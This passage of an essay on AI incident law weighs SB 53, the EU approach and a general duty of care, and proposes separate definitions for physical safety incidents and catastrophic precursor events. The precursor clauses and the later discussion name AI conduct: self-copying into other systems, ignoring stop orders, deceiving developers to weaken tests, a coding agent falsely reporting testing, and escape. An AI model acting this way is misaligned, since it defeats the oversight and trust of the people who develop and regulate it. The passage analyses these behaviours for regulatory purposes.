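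Expert help with biological weapons is the first route to catastrophe that SB 53 lists, yet a developer whose model gave such help probably wouldn't have to report it until a resulting weapon had caused harm. If the weapon killed 60 people, all three definitions would apply. If it killed 40 and injured nobody else, the EU's would clearly apply, but California's might not, because its casualty threshold for catastrophic risk is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

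### Avoidance, outdated numbers and a duty of care

In its work on AI incidents, the OECD (2023) wanted a definition that was "precise yet adaptable", but these aims conflict.

Companies can find ways around precise terms. One could stop training just below 10^26 operations, or describe a safety feature as a convenience. Drafters can make this harder. SB 53 counts the revenue of affiliates, so a large company can't escape the law's extra duties by putting its laboratory in a small subsidiary. The European Union also covers components whose failure would endanger health and safety, however the company describes them. Vague rules have loopholes too, since any company can claim that its precautions were reasonable.

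Some numerical thresholds also become outdated. Better training methods may let a smaller model do what once took 10^26 operations of training. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, might one day pose significant catastrophic risks and require another law. The harm of 50 deaths does not depend on the state of the technology, so it makes sense for a legislature to put the casualty figure in the statute and let a regulator update the computing threshold.

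Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* defends SB 53 for basing its rules on demonstrated rather than hypothetical risks. It also argues that reports will help lawmakers refine the rules, because the field still lacks agreed standards for dangerous behaviour. This is a reasonable case for starting small, but escape by an AI agent is now a demonstrated risk, so the same reasoning supports a rule on escapes.

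A general duty of care would make many of these definitions unnecessary. Negligence law, which Hart discussed, requires people to take reasonable care not to injure others. No legislature could list every precaution, so courts decide afterwards what was reasonable. Hart thought this worked where circumstances vary but have familiar features, as they do on roads.

A duty of care suits physical safety better than existential safety. Judges have centuries of cases about dangerous machines and can compare a robot arm with a mechanical press, but they have almost no experience with models that deceive their developers. Judges also set the standard after someone has been hurt, which would be too late for a permanent loss of control. A duty of care doesn't specify which events a company must report within California's 15-day limit.

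Hart described another method that fits advanced AI better. A legislature can require an industry to provide "safe systems of work" and appoint a specialist body to specify what that means, perhaps after hearing from the companies. Penalties apply only after the body has done so. Fixed rules remain useful where one fact outweighs almost everything else. Hart's example was killing, which the law can forbid with only a few exceptions. Lawmakers could specify which harms and events developers must report, and leave most of the precautions to a regulator.

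### A two-part definition

A law on these lines could define two kinds of event and avoid using the word "safety" to explain either of them:

> A *physical safety incident* occurs when the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to a death, an injury on the regulator's list of serious injuries, or damage to property or the environment above an amount that the regulator sets. A *catastrophic precursor event* occurs when a frontier model, during training, testing or use, does any of the following, even if it harms nobody: (a) enters another party's computer system, or copies itself there, without permission; (b) keeps acting after an authorised person has ordered it to stop; (c) gives its developer false information about its abilities or actions in a way that weakens a test or safeguard; or (d) gives a user expert-level help in making a biological, chemical,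 radiological or nuclear weapon. The second definition doesn't apply if researchers set out to produce the behaviour and its effects stayed inside the test environment.

The broken wrist falls under part 1, since a regulator could borrow aviation's list of injuries. The self-harm does too, if the injury is on the list and the chatbot contributed to it. The hidden hacking skills, the help with a weapon and the break-in at Hugging Face fall under part 2. Both parts apply if the arm broke the wrist because a frontier model ignored an order to stop.

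The loan refusal falls under neither part. This exclusion is deliberate, but it is acceptable only if discrimination law gives the applicant a remedy and someone has the money to enforce it.

Officials would also have to sort the reports by importance. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues include the handling of incident information among the choices California has to make early. Officials could start from Hong Kong's aviation procedure and give priority to events after which few independent defences remained.

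The definition still has an open texture. A frontier model might be driving a car over a railway crossing when the operator orders it to stop, and drive clear of the tracks before obeying. Clause (b) literally covers this delay, just as a ban on vehicles covers Fuller's truck, but nobody would want the car to stop on the tracks. A drafter could add an exception for delays that prevent injury, but developers might then claim it whenever a model was slow to obey.

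Clause (c) has a different weakness. It doesn't require proof that the model meant to deceive anyone, because researchers often can't tell, so it could cover a coding agent that wrongly reports having tested a piece of security software. Such mistakes may be very common, and a regulator could receive thousands of reports about them. Requiring intent would reduce the number of reports, but each developer would then have to decide what its model had intended.

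Part 1 leaves hard questions about causation. A person who self-harms after talking to a chatbot may have been ill for years, and the conversations may have made things worse, made no difference or delayed the injury. The phrase "directly or indirectly" allows a court to consider the chatbot's role but doesn't establish how large that role was.

Some dangers would never be reported. If a model deceives its developer, the developer can't report what it hasn't noticed. The gradual loss of control that Christiano describes might not include any single event that fits part 2, because each company could be following its own instructions while people's influence declined. Regulators would need other evidence, such as inspections and studies of how much people still decide for themselves.

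The definition also doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable. It establishes when a developer should file a report, but not how a regulator should respond. Two legislators could agree on the definition and still disagree about whether a developer that had filed three reports under part 2 should release its next model.
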